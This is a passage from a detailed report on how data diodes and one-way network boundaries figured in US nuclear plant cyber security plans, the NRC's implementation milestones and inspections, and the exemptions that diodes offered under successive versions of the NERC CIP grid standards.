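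Under the NRC's design, the control computer sends the reading through a diode to the historian at Level 3. A second diode carries it to a copy of the historian at Level 2, where the engineer opens it. If an attacker takes over the engineer's computer with a malicious email, they can read the temperature, but the second diode blocks any command they send to the Level 3 historian. If the attacker instead infects the Level 3 historian itself, perhaps through a contractor's laptop, the first diode still protects the turbine.

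Under NEI's Example 1, the reading passes through a firewall on its way to Level 3 and a diode on its way to Level 2. This doesn't help the attacker in the office, but it makes things much easier for the attacker on the historian, because only the firewall now separates the historian from the turbine. A mistake in the firewall's rules or a flaw in its software could let a command through. The intrusion detection system might detect the attempt, but somebody would then have to act in time.

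NEI did not say whether turbine controls count as safety assets, so their protection under Example 2 depends on how the plant classifies them. If the plant classifies them as safety assets, a diode separates the control computer from the historian, and an infected historian cannot send it commands. If the plant puts them in another category, the example doesn't determine how they are protected. A computer that controls door locks is a security asset, so the example requires only a boundary with firewall rules, and an attacker who defeated those rules could send the computer commands.

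If a plant system is fully isolated, its readings never cross a network. An operator reads them from a display and phones the engineer, or copies a file to a thumb drive. An attacker in the office has no network path to the system, but NRC staff warned in Regulatory Guide 5.71 that isolated systems are still vulnerable to malicious code on portable media such as thumb drives.

None of the designs protects the copy on the engineer's side. An attacker at Level 2 could change the displayed temperature and lead the engineer to ask the control room to reduce power unnecessarily. The attack should fail if the operators check the original reading, which they can see at Level 4.

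### Alternative controls

Boundaries are a small part of both documents. Most of their length goes to security controls for individual assets, on subjects such as passwords, logs, training and backups. The NRC adapted its list from federal standards with more than 100 controls, which agencies mainly use for office and data-centre computers. Some plant equipment cannot support them. Section 3.1.6 of NEI's template therefore gives a plant three ways to deal with each control:

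- It can implement the control as written.
- It can use an alternative, if it documents the reasons and an analysis showing that the alternative protects at least as well.
- It can leave the control out, if it documents that the "attack vector", the route an attack would take to the asset, does not exist.

One control, for example, limits failed logins, so more than three wrong passwords in an hour might lock the account. An old turbine controller may have no such feature, so the plant can record failed logins and alert trained staff as they happen. Another control locks the screen after 30 minutes without activity. Where a device cannot do this, the plant can restrict and monitor access to the room, and have guards check tamper seals. If a control would harm a safety function, for instance by slowing a system's response, the plant should not apply it and has to find an alternative.

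The third option is simple when a control concerns hardware that the asset lacks, such as wireless settings for a controller with no radio. It can also apply when the plant's only link to the business network is a diode pointing outward. Nobody can use that link to send the controller a login attempt or a command, so a control that guards only against that route is unnecessary. But an attacker could still reach the controller through its keyboard, an infected maintenance laptop or another computer at Level 4, and most controls guard against these routes too.

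A plant had to go through the controls for each asset on its list, which probably made diodes more useful than their exemption from the firewall conditions suggests. A diode closes one route to every asset behind it, so the plant could use the same reasoning for all of them. With a firewall, the plant would have to argue that the firewall's rules were correct and would stay correct.

The NRC's version of this process is stricter. Under Regulatory Guide 5.71, a plant may use alternatives only for the technical controls in Appendix B, and implements everything in Appendix C, which covers operations and management and repeats the rules on the direction of data flow. NEI allowed alternatives for both sets of controls, so a plant using its template could in theory replace the one-way rule itself if it could show equal protection. That would be hard to show for a firewall, since an attacker could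 rewrite its rules.

The NRC's version also requires an "attack tree" analysis, a branching map of the steps an attacker could take. NEI's version calls only for an analysis, which leaves more to the judgement of the plant's team and the inspectors who later read it.

### How optional guidance became enforceable

The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cyber Security Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Power Reactors*, a 2014 history of the guide, notes that only laws, regulations, licences and orders contain legally binding requirements. The guide's contents became binding on a plant through its licence.

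*Cooper Nuclear Station* (Wilkins, 2011), a letter enclosing the NRC's decision and the staff's evaluation, gives the dates of the steps that led to approval of the Cooper plant's plan in Nebraska. On 5 May 2010 the NRC told NEI that plants could use the template, except for its definition of "cyber attack", and on 7 June it approved a new definition. The Nebraska Public Power District, which holds Cooper's licence, submitted a plan based on the template on 20 July. This presumably replaced the plan it had filed by the November 2009 deadline. It then sent three supplements. The last, in March 2011, added balance-of-plant equipment that could affect reactivity. The NRC approved the plan on 27 July 2011.

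The company had used NEI's template for Cooper's plan, but NRC staff still checked the plan against the corresponding parts of Regulatory Guide 5.71. In section after section, they wrote that they had found no deviation from the guide. The company didn't have to follow the guide, but it needed the approval of staff who used the guide to judge its plan.

Departing from guidance also took extra work. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2010), which sets out how staff review applications to build and operate plants, is optional in the same sense, but an applicant that proposes a different method has to identify each difference from the acceptance criteria and explain why its method is acceptable. An applicant that copies the accepted text avoids this work.

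When the NRC approved Cooper's plan, it also amended the plant's licence to require the company to "fully implement and maintain in effect all provisions" of the plan. The NRC added similar conditions to the licences for the two reactors at Point Beach in Wisconsin and for Seabrook in New Hampshire. From then on, any commitment in the plan to use a data diode was binding. An inspector who found an ordinary cable bypassing the diode would not need to debate what "high assurance" meant, because the company had committed itself to a one-way boundary.

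The condition covers the whole plan, including the parts a company copied without much thought. It also came with a schedule for carrying out the plan, and Cooper needs the NRC's approval to change any of the dates. Both documents let the plant choose a particular diode, subject to their controls on purchasing.

The plan, rather than the guidance, binds the company, so a change to the guidance does not automatically change the company's duties. The NRC's 2023 revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71, which Utility Dive describes as clarifying issues from inspections, did not change the plans the NRC had already approved.

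Under 10 CFR 50.54(p), a company can change its security plan without the NRC's prior approval unless the change would make the plan less effective, in which case it first needs a licence amendment under 10 CFR 50.90. A company would not normally need an amendment to replace a firewall with a diode, but it probably would to replace a diode with a firewall, especially if it had left out other controls because it had the diode.

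A plan's wording determines how firmly it commits the plant to using diodes. If the plan calls for "deterministic devices" between two levels, as NEI's Example 1 does, the plant can choose either a diode or an air gap, but if it specifies a data diode at a named boundary, the plant must use one there. The NRC withholds parts of Cooper's application as security-related information, so the public can read the licence condition but not everything it requires the company to do.

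## 2010 to 2013: utilities use diodes to take equipment out of the grid rules

While nuclear plants wrote one-way boundaries into their security plans, other power companies bought data diodes to take equipment out of the grid rules. Under the first three versions of the CIP standards, equipment at an important power plant could be exempt from nearly all the requirements if it had no "routable" connection to the outside. Some vendors told utilities that a data diode removed that connection. In December 2011, NERC advised its auditors on whether it did, but later withdrew the advice. After that, a utility that relied on a diode could not be sure it had complied until an auditor checked.

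### The test in CIP-002

CIP-002 determined which equipment the other standards covered. Under NERC's *Standard CIP–002–3a*, a late form of version 3, a utility first devised a method for assessing risk. Once a year it used this method to list its critical assets, the power plants, substations and control centres that the grid most depended on. It then listed the digital equipment essential to operating each of them. An item of essential equipment counted as a critical cyber asset only if it met at least one of three conditions:

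1. It used a routable protocol to communicate outside the electronic security perimeter.
2. It used a routable protocol within a control centre.
3. People could reach it by dial-up, over a telephone modem.

A routable protocol puts a network address on each message so that routers can pass it from one network to another. The main example is the Internet Protocol (IP), which carries both TCP and UDP traffic. Many older grid devices instead communicate over serial lines, which join two pieces of equipment directly and don't need these addresses. A substation with only serial links and no modem met none of the conditions.

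A utility with no critical cyber assets had very little to do. The standard allowed it to record an empty list, as long as a senior manager or a delegate signed and dated the list every year.

People disagreed about these conditions before anyone applied them to diodes. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), the text of Order 706, summarises the arguments. The ISA99 Team objected to leaving out equipment with non-routable protocols because testing and experience had shown it was vulnerable. Another commenter, Energy Producers, wanted to keep the conditions because they were objective and left little room for argument over what was covered. FERC kept them, saying it lacked sufficient justification to remove them, but told NERC to consider the ISA99 Team's point. It also shared another commenter's worry that utilities would identify too few critical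 cyber assets, though it had no evidence yet that they would.

### Why power plants could use the exemption and control centres could not

Suppose a coal plant is on its owner's list of critical assets. The computers that control its boiler and turbine are essential, and they send readings over IP through a firewall to a historian in the company's offices. Because they use IP, the computers meet the first condition, and the company has to apply the other standards to them.

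The company now replaces the firewall with a unidirectional gateway, which still sends the readings to the offices, and disconnects any modems. The second condition doesn't apply because a power plant is not a control centre, and the third no longer applies because no modems are connected. If an auditor accepts that the gateway is not a routable connection, the first condition doesn't apply either. The plant is then still a critical asset, but it has no critical cyber assets.

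A diode could also keep a plant out of the rules in the first place. If a plant had no outside connection, its equipment was already exempt, and an ordinary network link for sending out data would have ended the exemption. The vendor Owl Cyber Defense describes a customer that used diodes to send data out "without altering NERC CIP compliance status". The example is in slides that Owl contributed to a 2021 training session, Jensen (2021), in *Why Consider Data Diodes for Substations?*

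A plant that received automatic instructions over IP about how much power to generate could not install an outward diode without blocking them. The owner would have needed another way to deliver the instructions, such as a telephone call or a serial line.

The test matched the danger poorly because whether equipment was exempt depended on the protocol it used, not on the direction of the data. A serial line could carry commands into a plant without meeting the first condition, while equipment behind a diode that let nothing in might still meet it by sending IP packets out.

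Gateway vendors had an answer to that last point. According to Jensen's slides, the sending side of Owl's products removes the address headers from each packet and passes only the contents across the link. The receiving side then builds new packets with new headers. Security Wizardry's *Waterfall One-Way*, an undated product listing, describes Waterfall's gateway as "non-routable" under the CIP definitions. A bare diode that passes ordinary UDP packets, like the one Story and den Besten built, fits that description less well, though it blocks return traffic just as well.

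The first condition was also slightly circular, because a utility had to assume an electronic security perimeter to work out whether it needed one. The condition referred to communication outside the perimeter, but CIP-005 required a perimeter only around equipment that the utility had already identified as critical.

None of this helped a control centre, which directs equipment at many sites. The second condition covered routable protocols used inside the centre, so operators' workstations and servers that communicated over a local IP network met it however the building was connected to the outside, even through a diode.

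### CAN-0024

On 15 December 2011 NERC issued Compliance Application Notice CAN-0024, "CIP-002 R3 Routable Protocols and Data Diode Devices". These notices advised auditors on how to apply a requirement. T&D World's *NERC Recognizes Security of Unidirectional Communications* (2012) reported in January that auditors were finding one-way equipment at more and more sites and that the notice explained when to treat it as non-routable.

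NERC had addressed only whether equipment behind a diode met the first condition in CIP-002. The article, much of which promotes Waterfall's products, made this sound like an endorsement. NERC's answer did not always favour vendors. According to SCADAhacker's *Guidance for Unidirection, Routable Communications* (2012), the notice treated some diode installations as using routable protocols and others as not. That document announced a webinar held later that month, presented by a Waterfall director, a control-system security specialist and a compliance consultant.

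The fullest account of how NERC distinguished between diode installations comes from Tom Alrich, who worked at Honeywell and wrote a personal blog about the CIP standards. In a post written after NERC withdrew the notice, Alrich recalled that a draft had warned against assuming that any diode broke the routable connection. In the final version, NERC separated installations into two types. "Embedded" diodes broke the connection, while "non-embedded" ones did not, or at least auditors could not assume they did.

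Alrich wrote that the reasoning had mystified some people, including CIP auditors. He did not explain what made a diode "embedded". A reader, Colin Robbins, suggested that NERC was worried that a mistake in the surrounding network could let traffic bypass the diode. Alrich replied that he saw no real justification for the distinction, and neither did the engineers he knew.

Robbins's guess is reasonable, because a separate diode depends on the cables and switches around it. The distinction could also have been about protocols, since a diode built into a gateway that removes the address headers is easier to call non-routable than one that passes IP packets unchanged. An auditor could have checked for either concern, but could not tell from the words "embedded" and "non-embedded" which one mattered.

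NERC withdrew the notice as part of a general move away from such notices. Alrich pointed out that no official guidance on diodes remained for version 3 or for version 4, its planned replacement.

### Audits without guidance

Version 4 gave power companies a new reason to ask about diodes. Under version 3, a company could keep a power plant out of the rules if its own risk assessment found that the plant was not critical. In April 2012 FERC found that these assessments generally did not identify critical assets adequately. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012) approved replacing them with a checklist of 17 criteria, including fixed thresholds for size and voltage. The number of control centres classed as critical would rise from 425 to 553. The owner of a large power plant could no longer use a risk assessment to exempt it, but could still argue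 that its equipment had no routable connection.

Alrich received two questions about diodes during a webinar on version 4, and two organisations called him afterwards to discuss them. He advised them not to treat a diode as a "get out of jail free" card. He based this advice on a long conversation with an auditor from one of NERC's regional bodies. The auditor said his team judged each diode on its merits by examining the details and drawing a diagram of the network, and had done so even while CAN-0024 was in force, because the notice was only advisory.

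Alrich asked the auditor how likely a company was to avoid any potential violations if it had a diode at a critical asset but had skipped the usual protections. The auditor would not give odds, saying he might find no violations or one for every requirement the company had not carried out. Other auditors had told Alrich that they would rarely, if ever, accept that a diode had broken the connection, so whether an installation passed could depend on the region.

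To illustrate the risk, Alrich imagined a company that relied on its diode and skipped 20 of the 40 or so requirements. Version 4 was due to take effect on 1 April 2014, and an auditor might not visit until April 2016. If the auditor then rejected the diode, the company would have been in violation of 20 requirements for 730 days. At the maximum of $1 million per requirement per day, the penalty would be $14.6 billion.

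Alrich expected any fine to be far smaller than that, but not close to zero. NERC's $10 million fine against one energy company in 2019 is a better guide to the scale. The length of the delay in his example is more realistic than the size of the fine. A company could save money for two years by relying on an interpretation that nobody had confirmed, then have to pay for both the protections and the penalty.

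A company could avoid this risk by installing a diode and still meeting all the requirements, but then the diode would not reduce its compliance costs. Alrich also doubted that the savings would last. He expected version 5 to follow version 4 within two or three years, and most of version 5's requirements would apply with or without an outside connection.

### How many utilities installed them

Most figures on early adoption come from vendors, and none show how many companies used a diode to claim the exemption. In January 2012, T&D World reported that Waterfall's gateways were in "many" conventional power plants under NERC's rules and at the majority of North America's nuclear generation utilities. This wording suggests that Waterfall had reached a larger share of the nuclear market than of the conventional one. The following year, *Unidirectional Security Gateways*, a conference paper by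 Ginter, Waterfall's director of industrial security, described the products as "deployed extensively" at both nuclear and conventional generators but gave no number.

In slides from October 2021, Owl claimed more than 100 "implementations" in the bulk electric system. One site can have several implementations, so this is not a count of power plants or companies. Owl also claimed in the slides that diodes keep equipment from being classed as critical cyber assets, a category that NERC had abandoned by then.

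The little evidence from utilities themselves also dates from 2021 and concerns substations. Jodi Jensen, who presented the slides, was planning a trial of diodes at the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that sells and transmits electricity. She reported that in an informal discussion among transmission companies, 13 said they had substations without external routable connectivity and 10 were interested in using diodes there. Only four had installed one in a substation. If the exemption led to widespread use of diodes in the early 2010s, that use was probably at power plants.

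### Whether the exemption was deserved

Vendors presented the exemption as a reward for better security. In slides for a talk, Ginter (2013) promised "absolute protection" from network attacks from outside and wrote that gateways improve security and save money. Waterfall Security Solutions' press release *NERC-CIP V5 Encourages Unidirectional Gateways* argues that one-way links are strong enough to justify fewer "secondary protective measures". Waterfall Security Solutions (2015) described lower compliance costs as only a "secondary driver" of sales, after protection from targeted attacks.

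Replacing a control system's only outside connection with a diode made the system safer from remote attack, whatever the company's reasons.

A company that used a diode to take equipment out of the rules could also drop protections against other kinds of attack. CIP-004 required training, identity checks and criminal record checks for people with access to critical cyber assets. CIP-006 required a physical security perimeter. CIP-008 and CIP-009 required plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them. A plant with a diode still needs these protections, because an employee with a grudge or a contractor with an infected laptop can harm the equipment without using the network link. It would have made sense to waive only the controls that guard against remote access, but under the test in CIP-002, either all of the controls applied or none did.

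Alrich and his readers discussed this problem using the example of Stuxnet, malicious software that reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on USB sticks. The plant had no outside network connection, and a reader named Scott concluded that if complete isolation was not enough, a diode would not be either. But he thought diodes reduced the danger indirectly, because people often carry drives and laptops into a plant to get data out, and a diode gives them a safer way to do it. Another reader, Joel, considered diodes the best protection against outside threats but doubted that anyone could have prevented Stuxnet, or that following any version of the CIP standards would stop a similar attack.

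Joel's point slightly weakens the case against the exemption, since the controls that companies skipped might not have stopped a very capable attacker. They would still have helped against ordinary ones. Alrich agreed that diodes were excellent protection and objected only to using them in place of the other requirements. He had noticed that at least one vendor seemed to be backing away from the claim that diodes could replace those requirements.

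FERC had already opposed the exemption when it approved version 4. NERC told FERC at the time that version 5 would end the "blanket exemption" for systems without routable connections and instead make connectivity a condition of specific requirements. FERC supported this change and said that keeping the exemption "would not adequately address risk". It was concerned that an attacker could strike many sites at once or use a small system to get into a larger one.

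A diode only partly addresses that concern. It protects a power plant from an intruder in the control centre, but malicious software carried into the plant could still send false readings or harmful files out to the control centre. Industry groups worried that FERC's reasoning might lead it to require protection for everything, and FERC agreed that protection should be applied reasonably.

FERC also resisted another way of shortening the list. One company had asked NERC whether laptops that were valuable but not strictly necessary for operating a critical asset counted as "essential" equipment, and NERC said they did not. According to the law firm blog Troutman Energy Report, FERC sent this interpretation back on 21 March 2013 because NERC had not adequately justified leaving such equipment unprotected.

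Version 4 never took effect. FERC approved version 5 in late 2013, before the April 2014 start date that Alrich had used in his example. FERC explained that under version 5, every covered system belonged at least to a low-impact category. A diode could still reduce how many requirements applied to a power plant, but it could no longer leave the plant with an empty list.

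## 2011 to 2017: nuclear plants install the devices and are inspected

The schedules that the NRC approved in 2011 gave operating nuclear plants until 31 December 2012 to install a diode to isolate their most important control systems, and left most of the work on individual devices for later. Nuclear plants could not use a diode to avoid their rules, as some utilities tried to do.

### Eight milestones

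10 CFR 73.54 gave plants a deadline for submitting a plan but none for carrying it out. Each company had to propose its own schedule, and the rule's text in eCFR requires the company's work to be "consistent with the approved schedule". The companies' dates for full compliance varied widely, which the NRC's *Description of Milestones 1 – 8* (2017) attributes to "valid site-specific operational and technical issues". To make sure that every plant had some protection in the meantime, NRC staff and the industry worked out seven interim milestones with a common deadline. Full compliance became the eighth:

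1. Set up a cyber security assessment team, drawn from departments such as operations, engineering, security and IT.
2. Identify the plant's critical systems and critical digital assets.
3. Install protective devices between lower and higher defensive levels.
4. Control the use of thumb drives, laptops and other portable equipment.
5. Watch for signs of tampering, for example during security patrols.
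6. Apply security controls to the assets that could affect the most critical equipment.
7. Start monitoring those assets and checking that the controls work.
8. Carry out the whole plan.

Milestones 3, 4 and 5 deal with three ways of reaching a control system: over a network, with a portable device, and in person. A plant could work on all three milestones before it had assessed every asset.

Perry Pederson, an NRC analyst who had led the review of every operating plant's plan, explained the milestones to a panel of the agency's safety advisers in June 2013. He said the staff wanted to make sure at the start that "the most cyber-sensitive systems are identified, isolated and protected" (NRC transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee Meeting*, 2013). Milestones 6 and 7 therefore covered only "target set" equipment, which a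 plant's guards must defend because sabotaging it could lead to a release of radiation.

### The wording of Milestone 3

NEI drafted a template for the schedules and sent it to the NRC on 28 February 2011, and the agency had no technical objection. NextEra, the owner of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, submitted a schedule that used the template, and the NRC made the schedule binding through the plant's licence. *Point Beach Nuclear Plant, Units 1 and 2* (Beltz, 2011), the letter enclosing the licence amendments and the staff's evaluation, gives the template's third milestone as "Install a deterministic one-way device between lower level devices and higher level devices".

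NextEra had described several of the milestone dates as "regulatory commitments", which a company can change on its own. NRC staff rejected that description. They had already written to every operating plant in May 2011, explaining that any change to an approved schedule, including the interim dates, would need the agency's prior approval.

A firewall does not fit the template's wording. An air gap arguably does, and Pederson told the advisers he would be happy with one.

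A plant that adopted this schedule therefore needed a one-way boundary by a fixed date. The wording came from the industry's trade association, and the NRC's approval of it was the closest the agency came to ordering operating plants to buy diodes.

In 2017, the NRC described the same milestone differently, without explaining the change, as calling for "either firewalls or deterministic diodes" that "prohibit or restrict" communication between levels. The later wording may cover all of a plant's boundaries, since one of the designs in NEI's plan template used a firewall at one boundary and a diode or air gap at another. Alternatively, the NRC may have let some plants use a firewall where the template called for a one-way device, or the wording may just be careless.

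The 2011 wording is better evidence of what plants promised, because it dates from the time of the promise and the NRC enforced the schedules that used it. In 2013 Pederson, who knew the plans well, also described Milestone 3 as a one-way device between Levels 4 and 3. The 2017 description comes from an appendix to *Update to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Cyber Security Roadmap* (McCree 2017), a progress report to the commissioners from the agency's executive director for operations. McCree wrote that the report did not present a change in strategy. Most plants likely committed to a one-way boundary, but the public documents don't rule out exceptions.

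### An argument for hardware

Charles Brown, the advisory panel's chairman, wanted the NRC to require one-way hardware that nobody could alter without "ripping it out". He told the June 2013 meeting about a plant where somebody left a firewall in two-way mode during a software update, and faulty code got back into the rest of the plant. Brown did not name the plant, so the story is hard to check, but a diode would have prevented that kind of mistake.

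He also argued that nuclear plants are badly suited to defences that need constant updates. A plant may be able to change its software only when it refuels, about every two years, while attackers change their methods daily. A unidirectional gateway eases this problem, although its proxies still need patches.

NRC staff had not settled whether to require hardware at new reactors. Tom Bergman, who managed engineering reviews for them, said that opinions within the agency ranged from no restriction to hardware only, and that some people would accept software under certain conditions. One proposal would have let a reactor designer depart from the NRC's design standard if it disclosed the weaknesses this created, so that the plant's eventual owner could deal with them. Sam Armijo, another adviser, asked why a designer who knew about a weakness wouldn't just fix it. Bergman replied that the agency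 would work this out while writing the rule.

This disagreement arose about six months after the Milestone 3 deadline. By then, the NRC had used operating plants' own schedules to get them to isolate their control systems, without first deciding whether its regulations should require hardware.

### What the plants installed

NEI announced in January 2013 that every American nuclear plant had met the deadline. Its blog post *Nuclear Power Plant Response to the Cyber Threat* stated that plants had isolated key control systems with "either air-gaps or robust hardware based isolation devices". The isolation covered power generation equipment as well as safety and security systems. McCree also reported that all operating sites completed the first seven milestones in 2012.

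NEI did not mention firewalls, which is consistent with the 2011 wording. It also did not say how many plants had chosen hardware over an air gap. This matters for estimating the number of diodes, because a plant could create an air gap without one by unplugging a cable. NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, a more recent public page, lists the same two options, also without numbers.

*Operating Nuclear Power Stations in a Regulated Cyber Security Environment* (Dorman, 2015) says each plant had to isolate its control systems by the end of 2012. Dorman managed cyber security services at AREVA, a nuclear supplier, and the passage follows NEI's post almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

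Vendors' claims are no more precise. The January 2012 claim that Waterfall's gateways were at the majority of North America's nuclear generation utilities came almost a year before the deadline. It also counted utilities rather than plants, so a company with ten plants would count once it had a gateway at one of them. Waterfall Security's *Securing the Digital*, a brochure for nuclear customers, calls the gateways a "plug-and-play replacement for firewalls". That overstates the similarity, because a gateway carries nothing inward.

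None of these sources gives an independent count of diodes at nuclear plants. McCree reported that plants had completed the milestone but didn't say what they had bought to do so. At the June 2013 meeting, NRC staff left the details of their first inspections for a closed session. There is good evidence that isolation was nearly universal by the end of 2012, but much less evidence of how many plants used diodes to achieve it.

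### The inspections of 2013 to 2015

The NRC began inspecting plants against the first seven milestones in January 2013 and had visited every plant by 2015. Pilot inspections had revealed common misunderstandings, so the NRC and NEI jointly issued seven sets of questions and answers, one for each milestone.

Inspectors checked a sample of systems at each plant. Barry Westreich, a manager in the NRC's security office, told the advisers that inspectors asked whether a system was at the right defensive level, whether the plant had installed the data diode, and whether someone could reach the system with portable media. Pederson added that inspectors wanted to see which equipment a plant had left off its list of critical digital assets, and why.

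McCree's report describes problems in three areas:

- **Missed assets.** Some plants left equipment off their lists because they wrongly thought the rule did not cover it, or had not noticed that it was digital.
- **Portable devices.** Some plants did not keep physical control of thumb drives and laptops, scan them properly, or stop people from moving them between defensive levels. Training and procedures were also lacking.
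- **Critical equipment.** Some plants misjudged which assets could affect critical equipment, or identified the right assets but did not apply all the controls correctly.

The list does not include boundary devices. Inspectors had specifically looked for them, and a missing diode is easier to spot than a missing entry in an inventory of a thousand assets, so McCree would probably have mentioned it if many plants had failed to install their devices. The omission therefore supports NEI's account of isolation. That account needs some support because NEI had been just as confident about portable devices. Its January 2013 post described plants as "well protected" from attacks like Stuxnet that spread through portable media, but inspectors then found weaknesses in that area at some plants.

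But the report summarises "key areas" rather than every finding, and the NRC was still evaluating the inspections when McCree wrote it. Inspectors who sample systems can also miss a forgotten cable elsewhere in the plant. McCree did not say whether the inspectors tested how the devices were set up or only confirmed that they were there.

Two of the reported problems could also have weakened the boundaries. A plant uses its list of assets to decide what to put behind a diode, so a device missing from the list could end up on the wrong side. A device that staff do not recognise as digital could even have a network connection that nobody has checked. The other problem involved thumb drives, which can carry malicious code past a diode when staff move them between defensive levels.

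The inspections could not show whether the diodes had stopped any attacks. A separate rule, 10 CFR 73.77, requires plants to report certain cyber security events, but it did not take full effect until May 2016. By then, the NRC had started a second round of visits, which continued through 2017, to check that plants had corrected the problems found in the first.

### 147 controls for every asset

Milestone 8 was a much larger project than installing a boundary. Most companies had committed to the roughly 147 security controls in NEI's plan template, and they had to address each one for every critical digital asset. When the industry wrote the template, it expected to do this for "small handfuls" of assets, according to NEI's *Cyber Security Control Assessments* (2017). Plants then identified many hundreds, and in some cases thousands, and even plants with no digital safety systems had long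 lists.

A plant with 1,000 assets would have to make 147,000 decisions about whether to apply a control, replace it or leave it out. At 15 minutes each, that would take one person about 18 years of full-time work. Plants could save time by assessing similar assets together, a service that Dorman's company offered.

Part of the burden came from the NRC's decision to treat all critical assets alike. Pederson told the advisers that the agency required security and emergency systems to be protected as strongly as safety systems, because the systems might share a network. An emergency notification system at Level 0, the level of the public internet, needed the same controls as a safety system at Level 4.

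The lists also kept growing because new designs add components to a plant's cyber security programme, as Knight, McBride and Horn point out in *Challenges During the Implementation of Cyber Security at Nuclear Power Plants*. They recommend assessing these during design, so that the components arrive with the right settings.

The NRC's 2017 description of the milestones called the work "a significant undertaking" but gave no cost estimate. When the NRC denied NEI's 2014 petition to narrow the rule, it recorded that NEI had also cited cost as a reason for the change.

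### Less work for less important assets

While the petition was pending, plants got some relief from a guidance document, NEI 13-10. It sorts critical digital assets by what could happen if an attacker took control of them, and reduces the work for those that could do less harm. NEI (2014) issued the second revision in December 2014, and the NRC approved the fourth for use by plants. The fifth, from February 2017, has four categories:

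| Category | Which assets belong in it | What the plant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | Assets that support only emergency functions, where the plant has an independent alternative it can use in time | Apply baseline controls and document the alternative |
| Balance of plant | Assets that could cause an unplanned shutdown or power disturbance but have no other important safety role | Apply baseline controls, plus extra technical controls if a failure could shut down the reactor |
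| Indirect | Assets whose compromise staff could detect and make up for before it harmed a safety or security function | Apply baseline controls and document an analysis of the timing |
| Direct | All other critical digital assets | Address the full set of controls in the plan |

The timing analysis is the most demanding part. Suppose a digital controller runs the cooling for a room of safety equipment, and the equipment would overheat eight hours after the cooling stopped. If operators check the room every four hours and can set up portable fans within an hour, the controller might count as indirect. The plant would have to document the eight-hour limit, the checks, the plan for the fans, and its reasons for believing that staff would act in time. The plant could not put the controller in a lower category just because it had a spare controller.

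This mainly reduced the work on technical controls, such as those on passwords and logs. Plants still had to address the remaining operational and management controls, but could often use existing plant-wide programmes. For direct assets, NEI provided ready-made assessments of some common types of equipment. It also let plants count a control once when that control protected several assets.

The approved plans already allowed a plant to replace a control with an alternative that protected at least as well, so NEI did not need a change to the rule or to the plants' licences. NEI argued that the baseline controls met this test for any asset that qualified for one of the three lower categories. This is a slightly odd use of "as well", because an asset with fewer controls is presumably easier to break into. NEI's argument was really that breaking into such an asset would do little harm.

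That argument works if an attacker cannot use a less important asset to reach a more important one. NEI recognised this for the balance of plant. It accepted fewer controls there partly because boundaries inside the plant isolate the safety equipment from it.

### The move to December 2017

Even with this help, plants took much longer to reach full compliance than to meet the interim milestones. They had less than two years between NEI's schedule template and the December 2012 deadline for the milestones, and McCree reported that all of them met it. Most companies postponed full compliance, eventually to December 2017, almost nine years after the NRC published the rule. McCree attributed the delay to the complexity of the work. The NRC planned to start inspecting the completed programmes in summer 2017 and continue for about three years.

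The owners of the new reactors then under construction at Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina had to have their whole programme in place before any fuel arrived, rather than phasing it in as existing plants did.

Some closed plants needed even more time. Faher (2017) reported that the NRC had given Vermont Yankee until July 2019 to finish its cyber security projects, although its owner, Entergy, was trying to sell it to a company that planned to dismantle it. McCree explained that 10 CFR 73.54 stops applying once a plant has permanently removed the fuel from its reactor and given the NRC the required certifications. The licence condition remains until the NRC agrees to remove it, so the buyer would have to finish the work if the sale went through.

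## 2013 to 2026: later grid rules narrow the exemption but keep an incentive

On 22 November 2013, FERC issued Order 791, approving version 5 of the CIP standards, which ended the exemption that could leave a power plant with no equipment covered by the standards. A large plant with a data diode is still exempt from many individual requirements, including some that have little to do with network connections. Companies, auditors and regulators have since disagreed about what counts as a connection, and a new requirement to monitor traffic inside the perimeter does not apply to medium-impact plants behind diodes.

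Version 5 rates equipment by how much its failure or misuse could harm the grid, whether or not it has an outside connection. It applies to "BES cyber systems", groups of devices that perform tasks the bulk electric system (BES) depends on. High-impact systems are mainly in large control centres. Medium-impact systems include those at the largest power plants and at important substations, and the rest are low-impact. FERC's *Revised Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2016) describes this approach as an improvement, partly because systems at all three levels would get mandatory protection. The low-impact requirements had few specifics, so FERC also told NERC to strengthen them.

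### What "bi-directional" does for a diode

Many version 5 requirements apply to a medium-impact system only if it has external routable connectivity. NERC defines this as the "ability to access" the system from a device outside its electronic security perimeter "via a bi-directional routable protocol connection". The full definition is in FERC's Order 887, *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (2023).

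An outward diode does not meet this definition, because nobody outside can use the link to reach the system and the link is not bi-directional. Under version 3, it mattered whether the diode carried ordinary IP packets, and vendors had to argue that their gateways were "non-routable". That no longer matters under version 5, so a bare diode made from $70 of parts seems to break connectivity as well as a commercial gateway does.

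A firewall set to "outbound only" still allows connectivity, because replies come back through it. The definition also refers to the "ability" to reach the system from outside, so a vendor's remote-support line counts even if the vendor uses it only twice a year. Connectivity is a property of the whole system, so a system with one such line has connectivity even if a diode is installed elsewhere.

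Alrich recalls in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?* that the drafters never defined two important words, "programmable" and "routable". "Programmable" helps determine what counts as a device under the standards. The drafters wanted to limit the number of definitions because any definition used in more than one standard had to go through the same balloting as the standards. The lack of a definition for "routable" causes little trouble for diodes, since a one-way link is not bi-directional whatever "routable" means, but it caused a lot of trouble for serial links.

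Version 5 also resolved the circular test in version 3 by applying the perimeter requirement to high- and medium-impact systems whether or not they have outside connections. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-005-8* (2024) explains that drawing a perimeter around an isolated network helps a company identify the other devices on that network that need protection.

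### A power plant before and after a diode

Suppose a coal plant has two 800-megawatt units that share a control network. An attacker on that network could stop both units, and their combined 1,600 megawatts exceeds the 1,500-megawatt threshold, so the control system is medium-impact. The system sends readings through a firewall to a historian in the company's offices. The firewall allows two-way IP connections, so the system has external routable connectivity.

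The company replaces the firewall with a unidirectional gateway and removes every other outside connection. The control system is still medium-impact, because the gateway does not change what would happen to the grid if both units stopped. But each CIP requirement has a column listing the systems it applies to, and many of those columns include medium-impact systems only if they have external routable connectivity. The main effects are:

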